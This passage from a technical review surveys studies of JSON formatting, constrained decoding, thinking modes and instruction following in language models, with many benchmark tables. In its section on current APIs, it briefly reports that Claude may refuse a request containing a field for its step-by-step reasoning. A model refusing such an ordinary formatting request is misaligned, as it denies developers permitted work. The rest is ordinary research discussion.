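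In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026), 21 models had only to copy facts into a JSON record. Enforcing the format in the decoder raised the first-attempt accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 0% to 75% but lowered that of Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35%. The benchmark had only four records, so each one accounts for 25 points. Still, the Hermes result is hard to explain if the decoder hurts accuracy only by interrupting reasoning, since the task needed hardly any. The decoder may have blocked a code fence or an opening remark that the checking program would have accepted.

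### Weaker models and heavier schemas

Fan offers another explanation, that how much formatting hurts performance depends on the model's spare capacity. Four commercial models answered 100 of the hardest competition problems in the MATH collection, first with a simple request to think step by step and then with JSON schemas of increasing length. No decoder enforced the schemas.

| Model | No format (%) | Answer field only (%) | Light schema, 117 characters (%) | Medium, 177 characters (%) | Heavy, 1,774 characters (%) |
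|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

The light schema, which has one field for the reasoning, barely reduced performance. The heavy schema has fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, and each step with a check, and it greatly reduced the performance of every model except Sonnet. GPT-4o's performance collapsed when the schema had no field for reasoning, because the model stopped reasoning.

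A long schema also makes the prompt longer and asks for more content. To separate these effects from the format itself, Fan wrote a prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 88.7% with the simple prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with the JSON prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3%. The extra demands therefore accounted for 8 to 9 points of each model's loss, and the JSON format accounted for the rest.

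For Haiku, though, the remaining accuracy loss came mostly from a length limit. With 2,048 tokens per reply, 49% of its JSON replies were cut off. With 8,192, its accuracy rose to 84.0%, within 5 points of its unformatted score. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and gained almost nothing when it was raised, so the evidence that a format can crowd out reasoning comes from GPT-4o-mini's results.

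Fan's claim that strong models are safe is also weaker than the table suggests. Two later runs of Sonnet with the heavy schema scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%. Fan attributes this to a change in how Anthropic served the model, since its other scores stayed the same, but nobody outside the company can check. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, solved 96.2% of 133 AIME problems without a format and 91.0% in JSON. The seven-problem difference could be chance, and the gap shrank to 2.3 points when Fan turned on the model's thinking. If the loss is real, Lee and colleagues may have found newer commercial models resistant because the tests were too easy for those models.

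Fan next asked the models to reason freely before writing the JSON in the same reply. Haiku recovered 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini 87%. Length may again explain part of Haiku's recovery, but GPT-4o-mini's recovery supports the advice to think first and format later.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies that disagree about enforcing the format in the decoder all tested Qwen3-8B, so the model alone cannot explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON lowered its score on competition mathematics by 9.1 points, and that enforcement increased the total loss to 15.6. Verma found that the request raised its score on grade-school problems by 4.2 points, and that enforcement then lowered it by 1.2. Nguyen and colleagues found that enforcement raised its score on a letter task by 1.4 points.

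Problem difficulty probably accounts for much of this. A model that solves over 90% of the problems can write less working without losing much accuracy, and Fan likewise found no significant format effect on grade-school problems for any of the four models. Scoring also matters, because Lee and colleagues credited correct answers in broken formats, which makes the decoder look worse, while Nguyen and colleagues marked them wrong, which makes it look better. The schemas also differed in length and in how much room they left for reasoning.

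A decisive experiment would test the same models on easy and hard problems, using every combination of prompt (no format, the same content requested in prose, a light schema, a heavy schema), constrained decoding (off, on for the whole reply, on only after the reasoning) and reasoning trace (off, on). It would allow enough tokens for every reply to finish, and score each reply once for the answer alone and once for the answer in the right format. Researchers could then examine the answers lost under constrained decoding. If these had all come from invalid replies, as the proof predicts, researchers would still need to find out what the model was doing in those replies that the format prevented. Lee and colleagues' design has most of these conditions but no detailed prose prompt, and Fan's has the prose prompt but no constrained decoding.

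The dispute may matter less for reasoning models than it seems, because most of these measurements come from models that have no reasoning trace or had it switched off. In Lee and colleagues' tests with the trace on, requiring a format lowered the open-weight models' scores by at most about 3 points on any of the three reasoning tasks, averaged over all formats and prompts and over runs with and without a decoder enforcing the format. The decoder could still add to the loss. SmolLM3-3B, which had the largest loss, dropped about 2 points on mathematics without the decoder and about 5 with it.

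### Thinking and structured output in current APIs

Commercial services now build in this separation between reasoning and formatting. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation, the developer sends a JSON schema with the request, and the service compiles it into a grammar that Claude's tokens must match. A version of the page that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1 specifies that the grammar applies only to the final response, leaving the thinking unconstrained, as in the worked example.

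The service also adds a system prompt that describes the format, so developers cannot test the request and the decoder separately. Anthropic promised in its launch announcement, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, that the feature would work "without any impact to model performance". Lee and colleagues' results for Haiku 4.5 are consistent with that, since its accuracy rose slightly with enforced JSON. Fan's results for Opus 4.7 suggest some caution on very hard problems, but Fan requested JSON in the prompt and did not use this feature.

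The homework program would need a few changes to use it. Anthropic warns that Claude may refuse a request that includes a field for its step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. The order of the fields can also change, because required fields come before optional ones. If "answer" were required and "explanation" optional, a model with its thinking off would have to give a number before explaining it.

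The guarantee has exceptions. A refusal or a reply that hits the token limit may not match the schema, and values from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. The grammar also cannot enforce minimum or maximum values for numbers, or a maximum text length. Most of Anthropic's software libraries move such limits into the field's description, where they become ordinary instructions, and some check the reply afterwards. A word limit therefore still depends on prompting or training, even with constrained decoding.

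Developers used to get JSON by defining a tool (a function that the model can ask the program to run) and forcing the model to call it, so that the answer arrived as the tool's inputs. Fan found that this cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 60% to 10%, because the model, which has no reasoning trace, wrote only the inputs and no working. Claude Fable 5.1, which always thinks before it answers, rejects forced tool calls, and Anthropic has kept this restriction in Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* tells developers who forced a tool call only to get JSON to use structured outputs instead.

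When a program does need tool calls, enforcing the schema improves their form much more than their content. In Verma's tests, enforcement made all of Qwen3-8B's calls valid, up from 84.5%, but the share with the right function and inputs rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's calls were already all valid, and enforcement left its accuracy at 55.5%.

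## Whether thinking before answering causes the format failures

Letting a model reason before it formats its answer protects task accuracy but may not protect format compliance. Li and colleagues argue that reasoning distracts a model from the user's constraints. If so, developers should switch thinking off when a request mainly needs an exact format. Another explanation is that the developers of early reasoning models concentrated on mathematics and code and neglected instruction following. In that case, the remedy is to train the model on constraints or use a newer one.

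### The evidence for distraction

Li and colleagues tested mostly ordinary models. Each model answered directly in one run and was prompted to think step by step about the constraints in the other. The prompt told it to write its thinking after the label "THINK:" and its answer after "ANSWER:". They used ComplexBench and IFEval, and for IFEval they scored each constraint separately under the loose criteria.

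The paper reports that 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when they thought before answering, but its results table lists only 13 models, 12 of which did worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost the most, falling from 75.2% to 59.0%. Every model also did worse on ComplexBench, though DeepSeek-V3 lost only 0.1 points.

The large losses came from step-by-step prompting, while models trained to think scored only slightly lower on IFEval than their non-thinking counterparts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% with its optional thinking mode off and 90.2% with it on. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%, and R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model, scored 83.3%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs may differ in training as well as in thinking.

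They also read all 541 IFEval prompts and over 1,000 from ComplexBench to see where thinking mattered. It helped with structure, such as valid JSON or quotation marks around the whole reply, and with unusual wording rules, such as using the letter q six times. In one prompt, a cover letter had to end with exactly "Call me at 631-481-4867". Only the reply without thinking got this wrong, by adding a full stop. Thinking hurt when the reasoning focused on content and the reply exceeded a word limit or used forbidden capitals. It also led models to add explanations or translations that broke a rule, such as English text in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

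In one of the failures that Li and colleagues print, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an Italian haiku without commas, as instructed, but the reply was marked as a failure because the thinking contained commas. Li and colleagues say they scored the answer, so it is unclear how many results this problem affects. However, their scores for distilled reasoning models are suspiciously low. They report 30.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, about half the 60.8% that Qin and colleagues measured before training the model, even though no way of scoring IFEval is more lenient than the one Li and colleagues used.

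### What attention can show

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention. When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads distributes weights over all the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to 1. GPT-4o marked the set $C$ of prompt tokens that state the constraints. For each layer $l$ and each new token $t$, the researchers averaged the weights over the heads to get $a_j^{(l,t)}$, the attention to token $j$, and then averaged over the marked tokens:

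$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

They averaged the model's attention to the constraints over the tokens of the answer, then subtracted the average with thinking from the average without it. The difference was usually positive, meaning that attention to the constraints was lower after thinking. The drop was larger on average when thinking made compliance worse, especially in the early and middle layers. The plots cover only two ordinary models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

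Part of the drop occurs because the trace adds tokens that share the model's attention. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, so each token has a weight of 0.01 when the answer begins. If a 400-token trace comes before the answer, each token's weight is 0.002. The measure falls by 80%, even though the model still gives the constraints the same weight as every other token. The measure also misses attention to constraints repeated in the trace, such as a copy of "no commas", because $C$ includes only the prompt.

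The contrast between successes and failures is better evidence, because dilution would explain it only if the failures had longer traces. Li and colleagues found little relationship between the length of the thinking and its effect on IFEval compliance, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.15. The two distilled reasoning models had the most negative correlations, which gives some support to Fu and colleagues' finding that long traces lower compliance. But low attention could still be a symptom of a failing reply rather than its cause. To test that, researchers would have to increase attention to the constraints and see whether compliance improves.

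### Four attempted remedies

Li and colleagues tried four ways to recover the loss. The table shows the percentage of IFEval constraints that seven of their models met.

| Model | Direct answer | Thinking | With examples | With self-checking | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
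| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.9 | 25.1 | 30.1 | 36.4 | 26.2 | 30.1 |

The few-shot prompt included four typical failures, corrected by hand, each with its thinking and answer. It restored Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance but sharply reduced that of every Llama model. The prompt's layout may have contributed to the drop, because the examples came after the user's instruction and a weaker model could have continued from the last example instead. Layout cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same layout raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on ComplexBench from 60.2% to 66.8%.

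Self-checking used a second call, in which the model received the instruction, its thinking and its answer, stated whether the answer met every constraint, and rewrote it if not. This was the best remedy for about half of the models on IFEval, but it made the weakest ones worse, probably because they judge their own work badly. On ComplexBench, it lowered the scores of 10 of the 14 models, including DeepSeek-V3, which fell from 71.1% to 65.2%.

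**Letting the model decide.** The model read the instruction and answered whether reasoning would help. Most models answered yes too often. The two larger Llama models in the table scored exactly the same as when they always reasoned. On ComplexBench, the method raised every model's score, with the largest gain for Llama-3.2-1B, from 26.0% to 36.2%.

For each model, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the prompts to predict whether thinking would improve compliance. They tested this classifier on the other half, using its predictions to decide when the model should think. They recommend this method most strongly because it improved nearly every model's compliance on both benchmarks.

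That recommendation depends on comparing the classifier with always asking for step-by-step thinking. The classifier beat direct answers on IFEval for only 3 of the 13 models listed, so for most models, never asking for step-by-step thinking would have worked at least as well. Self-checking beat direct answers for seven models, but it used a second call, and Li and colleagues did not test direct answers with a second call.

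### One model with thinking on and off

In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran a better-controlled test on five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. Thinking can be turned on or off in all nine, so the weights and prompts were the same in both modes, and the checker read only the final answer. The table shows the share of IFEval prompts on which each model met every constraint under strict scoring, and the share whose result changed in either direction between the two modes.

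| Model | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Result changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | 11.5 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | 24.4 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | 21.6 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 23.5 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | 18.9 |

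The net effects are small. Even for Qwen3-1.7B, thinking fixed the responses to about 45 prompts and broke the responses to about 64, a difference that could be due to chance. But every Qwen3 model did worse with thinking and no Hunyuan model did, which is hard to explain if thinking always distracts the model.

The type of constraint mattered more than the model. Thinking helped with constraints that require counting or planning across the whole reply, such as a number of words, a letter's frequency or a number of highlighted sections. It hurt with constraints that a single slip breaks, such as no commas, all lower case or an exact closing phrase. Across the Qwen3 models, thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points on the planning constraints and lowered it by 8.5 on the exact ones. Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints after seeing these results, so some difference was guaranteed. The Hunyuan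 models are the real test, and all four showed the same split, with gains of 10.6 to 20.1 points on the planning constraints and losses of 5.3 to 9.6 on the exact ones.

These results only partly match Li and colleagues' case analysis. In both, thinking made models worse at following rules about commas, lower case and the language of the reply. However, Li and colleagues listed word limits among the things thinking harms and JSON among the things it helps, whereas Senthil Kumar found that thinking improved compliance with word counts and had no consistent effect on JSON. So turning thinking on or off may make little difference to a developer who needs only valid JSON.

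Longer answers explain much of the loss on exact constraints, since every extra sentence is another chance to break a rule such as "use no commas". Qwen3's final answers were 11 to 67 words longer on average with thinking on, depending on the model. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This comparison leaves out the replies that thinking changed most, so it may understate the remaining loss. Asking for a short answer might recover some compliance, but Senthil Kumar did not test that.

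The models also broke rules they had discussed while thinking. Senthil Kumar used a search-ranking model to score how closely each trace discussed its constraint. For planning constraints, the average score was 2.82 in the 39 cases where a model succeeded without thinking and failed with it, compared with 0.99 where it succeeded both ways. In those 39 cases, the model may still have lost track of the rule later, while writing the answer, which is the stage Li and colleagues measured.

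Some of the effect may begin before the model writes any trace. The thinking switch slightly changes the text the model reads, and so changes its internal activations. Senthil Kumar copied activations from the successful run into the failing one, one component at a time, and generated the reply again. Copying at least one component fixed 52% of the 156 failures on exact constraints that appeared only with thinking on, and 31% of the 59 failures on planning constraints that appeared only with thinking off. However, a reply that changes with the switch may be so close to the boundary between passing and failing that almost any disturbance would change it back.

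### Newer models at different thinking levels

Thinking helps much more on a harder test from late 2026. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,245 conversations of four to ten user turns, each with one to three IFBench constraints spread across the turns. The model's last reply has to meet all the constraints. The researchers varied the amount of thinking in three models.

| Model | Thinking setting | Tasks with every constraint met (%) |
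|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Off | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | On | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Off | 22.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | On | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Low effort | 12.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Medium effort | 16.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | High effort | 23.1 |

Thinking raised the Qwen3.5 models' scores by 12 to 15 points, about twice the 7 points gained by moving from the 4-billion-parameter version to the 27-billion one. It also increased the average output from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

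Thinking slightly lowered Qwen3's score on IFEval and greatly raised Qwen3.5's score on ComplexIF. Qwen's training may have improved between the two generations, but the tests also use different constraints. Many ComplexIF constraints involve counting, such as putting a keyword at an exact position, and Senthil Kumar found that thinking helps with those. Running both generations on both tests would show which change matters more.

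Xu and colleagues also found that models met constraints from the first turn as often as those from the last. This is some evidence against the idea that models forget constraints that are further back in the context, though four to ten turns of conversation may affect a model differently from thousands of tokens of its own reasoning.

More thinking does not always improve performance on tasks that require exactness. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt contained one example, and Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with or without thinking on four easy tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for agents, where higher effort often raised overall success but failed some tasks that lower effort had solved.

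Comparisons between models suggest that training matters more than whether a model thinks before answering. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested 13 models on 600 business queries with rules about format, tone, scope and procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the violations, and the table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Thinking | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | Yes | 660 |
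| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 731 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 782 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 812 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,061 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 1,094 |
| GPT-4o | No | 1,121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 1,202 |

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that reasoning significantly improves instruction-following. Only the two Gemini 2.5 Flash runs test this within one model, and the run with thinking had 9% fewer violations. However, two other models run without thinking did better than o4-mini and R1, which both used it. Claude Sonnet 4's ranking is less certain because it graded its own replies.

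A model's size doesn't reliably predict how often it breaks the format either. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) asked five models to extract data from research articles as JSON. Given one article at a time, Qwen3.5 9B produced broken output 65.4% of the time and the 122-billion-parameter version 41.5%. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 never did, and GPT-5.4 did so 5.4% of the time. Nearly all of Qwen's failures used the wrong field name for the list of results, an error that constrained decoding can prevent. Putting all of a subject's articles into one prompt of over 100,000 tokens reduced the Qwen failure rates to 16.9% and 10.3%, so long prompts were not the cause.

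### Many instructions at once

Most tests of how thinking affects format compliance use only one to three constraints, but a company's standing instructions may contain dozens. The 14 models that Xu and colleagues tested passed an average of 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual constraints met stayed between 33% and 40%, so adding a second or third constraint did not make the others harder to meet.

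Models also follow a smaller share of their instructions when the list is longer. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested models on up to 20 instructions drawn at random from a pool of 22 and measured the share each model followed.

| Model | 1 instruction (%) | 5 (%) | 16 (%) | 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 | 82.7 | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.9 | 82.3 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
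| GPT-5-mini | 96.4 | 84.5 | 25.9 | 20.0 |

No model could have scored 100% on the longest instruction lists, because Anand and Chattaraj did not remove contradictions. The pool includes both "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words", and valid JSON is incompatible with nine other instructions, such as those requiring markdown headings. A model may therefore fail nine instructions by following the JSON one, but only one by ignoring it. In an example from the paper with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini returned valid JSON and broke four of the others. Its low scores may partly reflect which of the conflicting instructions it followed, so they are weak evidence that it follows instructions badly.

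About 12% of the 216 pairs of requirements that a reply could satisfy failed together more often than their separate failure rates predict, so contradictions do not explain all the failures. For example, no reply had both exactly five bullet points and a section of assumptions.

Anand and Chattaraj also tested a prompting remedy, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each list once to group related instructions, merge overlapping ones and state which of two conflicting rules takes priority. On lists of 8 to 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's share by 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3, but made no clear difference to Sonnet's. Reordering the list or padding it with extra words barely helped the two weaker models, so the gain seems to come from the rewriting. A developer can reuse the rewritten prompt for every request.

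*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested up to 160 rules for a short essay. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 93.8% of replies with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models showed a similar decline. Meeting every rule gets harder as the list grows, even if compliance with each rule stays the same. If the rules were independent, Sonnet's results would imply 99.4% compliance per rule with 10 rules and 96.5% with 40. At 96.5%, about 6% of replies would still meet all 80 rules, so compliance per rule must have continued to fall.

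Some of the failures in Eliav's study came directly from the model's planning. When Gemini 3.5 Flash received 40 or more rules as prose or as a table, its visible reply often contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. Some replies from the two Qwen models also contained planning text or a second copy of the essay, even though their thinking was switched off, so switching off thinking does not guarantee that planning stays out of the answer.

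The strongest models handle many constraints well when each applies to a small part of the reply. Goldstein and colleagues tested documents with up to 80 constraints and measured the weighted share each model met. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each constraint applied to one section, but only 0.71 when constraints applied to the whole document, even though those prompts had far fewer constraints. Claude Fable 5 dropped from 0.88 to 0.65, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, dropped from 0.95 to 0.84. Developers may therefore get better compliance by attaching rules to particular sections or fields.

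### A comparison that would settle the dispute

The on-off tests make it unlikely that thinking always harms compliance, but the consistent loss on exact constraints could still come from either cause. To separate them, researchers would need to vary training and thinking independently. They could take one reasoning model, give a copy of it further training on constraints in both modes, and test the two versions with thinking on and off. For each version, the effect of thinking on the compliance of the final answer is

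$$\Delta = C_{\text{on}} - C_{\text{off}}$$

If thinking is inherently distracting, $\Delta$ for exact constraints should stay negative after the extra training. If developers had neglected those constraints, $\Delta$ should rise to about zero or above. The test should use constraints absent from the training data, allow enough tokens for every reply to finish, and compare answers of similar length. A further run could replace the reasoning trace with irrelevant text of the same length to test whether distance from the instruction is enough to cause the loss.

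Qwen3-32B would be a convenient model to start with, because Senthil Kumar has already measured it in both modes, and Goldstein and colleagues have published the data they used to train it on constraints.

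## Whether the reasoning trace itself can be made to follow a format

A developer may also want the reasoning trace to follow instructions. The homework program might show pupils the trace, which helps only if it is in a language they can read. Capping the trace's length would limit the cost of each problem. If every step had a fixed layout, a program could check the steps as well as the result.

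Reinforcement learning usually does little to train a model to follow instructions about the format of its reasoning trace, because it rewards the answer and, at most, the markers around the trace. DeepSeek's language reward for R1 was an exception. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (Leng, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also points out that if a trace skips a required step but still reaches the right answer, it earns the full reward, so training reinforces the flawed reasoning.

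### The ReasonIF benchmark

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow instructions about the trace. They added one of six kinds of instruction to each of 300 questions, drawn from five collections that range from grade-school word problems to AIME and graduate-level science. The instructions were to reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with an exact disclaimer, wrap the reasoning in JSON, use only capital letters, or use no commas. They tested six open-weight reasoning models with 14 to 671 billion parameters and left out commercial models because their APIs did not provide the traces.

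Each model received every question twice, once with the instruction applied to the trace and once with it applied to reasoning that the model had to write out in its final answer. On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time in the trace and 57.3% in the answer. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, complied 25.0% and 78.7% of the time.

Some of this gap may be due to length. When a model writes out its reasoning in the answer, it has already solved the problem in its trace, so the second version is probably much shorter and gives the model fewer chances to break a formatting rule by using a comma or a lower-case letter.

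No model produced a JSON trace or one entirely in capitals, although GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction 75% of the time in its answers. Models were best at following language instructions. DeepSeek-R1 used the requested language every time, and the others scored at least 27%. However, 14 of the 52 language instructions asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would also score 27%.

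The word limit was harder to design, because a single limit would be easy for a terse model and nearly impossible for a wordy one. Kwon and colleagues ran the questions without any instruction and set the limit at the 20th percentile of the word counts, so that a model that ignored it would pass about 20% of the time. The paper's main text describes a separate limit for each model and collection, but according to the appendix, the limits came from the word counts of GPT-OSS-120B, which usually writes the shortest traces. If the appendix is right, the other five models faced a stricter test.

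If the main text is right, a model that ignored every instruction and always reasoned in English would score about 8%. About half of the 15.6% average could therefore be accidental.

Trace compliance was also lower on harder questions. Across the five collections, each model's trace compliance rose with its accuracy, and the correlation averaged 0.78. Longer traces on hard questions might explain this, so Kwon and colleagues also calculated the correlations with trace length held constant. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1, but hardly changed for the two GPT-OSS models. With only five collections, all these correlations are imprecise.

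Compliance in the answer also fell on hard questions. Qwen3-235B's compliance was 69.8 points higher in the answer than in the trace on grade-school problems, but only 26.2 points higher on AIME. Its trace compliance was already low, so most of the narrowing must come from lower compliance in the answer.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same test

Kwon and colleagues first tried changing the prompt. They suspected that models might be failing to identify which part of their output counts as the reasoning trace, so they named the markers that enclose it in the prompt. This made no significant difference in any of the three models they tested.

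When a trace broke its instruction, they then told the model so, showed it the trace and asked it to answer the question again. Compliance rose by an average of 16.6 points but stayed below 45% for every model. Most of the improvement was on the word limit, and Kwon and colleagues warn that it may be partly accidental, since models often reason more briefly when they respond to an earlier attempt. The study also didn't compare these results with a plain second attempt, which would have fixed some failures without any feedback.

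For the fine-tuning test, the researchers had GPT-OSS-20B answer a separate set of prompts, then edited its reasoning traces to follow the format instructions. A program made the edits for capitals, commas, JSON and disclaimers, while GPT-4o rewrote traces to meet the language and word-limit instructions. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the edited examples.

| Training examples | Trace compliance (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
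|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 77 |
| 238 | 27 | 73 |
| 953 | 44 | 68 |

After training on the first 238 examples, the model's compliance rose from zero to 35% for capitals, 14% for disclaimers and 9% for JSON. Compliance with the word limit fell, perhaps because 28% of the edited word-limit examples were too long, but recovered to 38% after the full set of 953. The model answered about 12 fewer questions correctly after 238 examples, which could be chance, and about 27 fewer after 953. Kwon and colleagues attribute the larger loss to overfitting, as the training prompts were unlike the test questions.

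The 16-point gain from 238 examples is about the same as the average gain from the follow-up message, so this experiment does not show that fine-tuning is much more effective than prompting. The advantages of fine-tuning are that it improved formats other than the word limit and needs only one trace per question. However, the training and the test used the same six kinds of instruction, so the result does not show whether the model would follow other kinds.

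### What happens to the answer

Puerto and colleagues tested whether training models to follow some instructions helps them follow new ones. They had another model rewrite R1's reasoning traces for grade-school problems to follow instructions such as writing a bulleted plan, imitating Albert Einstein or reasoning by elimination. They used low-rank adapters to train six Qwen3 and Phi 4 models on the rewritten traces, then tested them on IFEval and MathIF, whose constraints do not overlap with those in the training data.

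Trace compliance rose in every model, but answer compliance fell sharply, so Puerto and colleagues trained a second adapter for the answer. The software switches adapters when the model closes its trace, and the switch takes about 13 milliseconds. The table shows the results for three of the models on MathIF, excluding its grade-school problems.

| Model | Version | Trace constraints met (%) | Answer constraints met (%) | Problems solved (%) |
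|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 36.7 | 59.9 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trace adapter throughout | 61.8 | 37.0 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Adapters swapped | 62.0 | 76.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Original | 36.2 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Trace adapter throughout | 53.1 | 25.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Adapters swapped | 53.1 | 82.6 | 28.0 |
| Phi 4 14B | Original | 34.5 | 79.1 | 40.7 |
| Phi 4 14B | Trace adapter throughout | 45.7 | 32.7 | 23.8 |
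| Phi 4 14B | Adapters swapped | 45.9 | 66.2 | 25.8 |

The original models' trace scores are higher than in ReasonIF, possibly because a long trace meets some constraints, such as including a keyword, by accident. The gains from training are large enough to show that some of the skill transferred.

Swapping adapters restored and even improved answer compliance in the Qwen3 models, but it did not restore their math performance. Puerto and colleagues attribute this to the small training set and to the trade-off between reasoning and instruction-following that Fu and colleagues describe. The source of the traces may also matter, because a model that has learned to write short traces for grade-school problems may stop too early on an olympiad question.

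### Language

Asking a model to reason in a particular language works poorly on hard problems, but a developer who controls how the trace begins can start it in that language. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open-weight models on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages. When told which language to reason in, the 32-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 did so on 46.3% of AIME problems. When the researchers began its trace with "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", translated into the chosen language, the model continued in that language 97.9% of the time, but its accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%.

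On grade-school problems, the same opening raised the model's language compliance from 94.0% to 98.8% without reducing its accuracy. An opening sentence is well suited to controlling the language of a trace because a model tends to continue in the language it started in. It would probably do less to keep commas out of a trace thousands of words long.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on 100 translated traces for each of three languages. Compliance rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and about 80% for Japanese, but accuracy fell again. Using 250 examples instead of 100 did not reliably help.

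They found that the full DeepSeek-R1 also reverted to English when asked to reason in French, whereas ReasonIF reports that it always used the requested language, including in 11 French tasks. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different versions of the model.

Compliance with a requested reasoning language can drop sharply as problems get harder. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) asked models to reason and answer in eight languages at four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasoned in Bengali on 97.9% of the easiest problems but only 1.6% at the next level, while its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% as the model stopped reasoning in the language. Harder problems should lower accuracy, so the model probably reasoned better in its stronger language.

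This collapse does not affect every model. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic at any difficulty level. On the hardest problems, it still gave its final answers in the requested language at least 90% of the time for each of the eight languages, so checking only the answers would have missed its failure to reason in Arabic.

### Length and structure

Length is easier to control because a program can measure it and include it in the reward. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2000 tokens" to each mathematics problem and used this reward:

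$$r = \mathbb{I}(y = y^*) - \alpha\,|n^* - n|$$

The first term is 1 if the answer $y$ matches the correct answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The requested length is $n^*$, the actual length is $n$, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. With a target of 2,000 tokens, a correct reply of 2,500 tokens scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. A wrong reply of exactly the right length scores 0, so a correct reply scores higher unless it misses the target by over 3,300 tokens.

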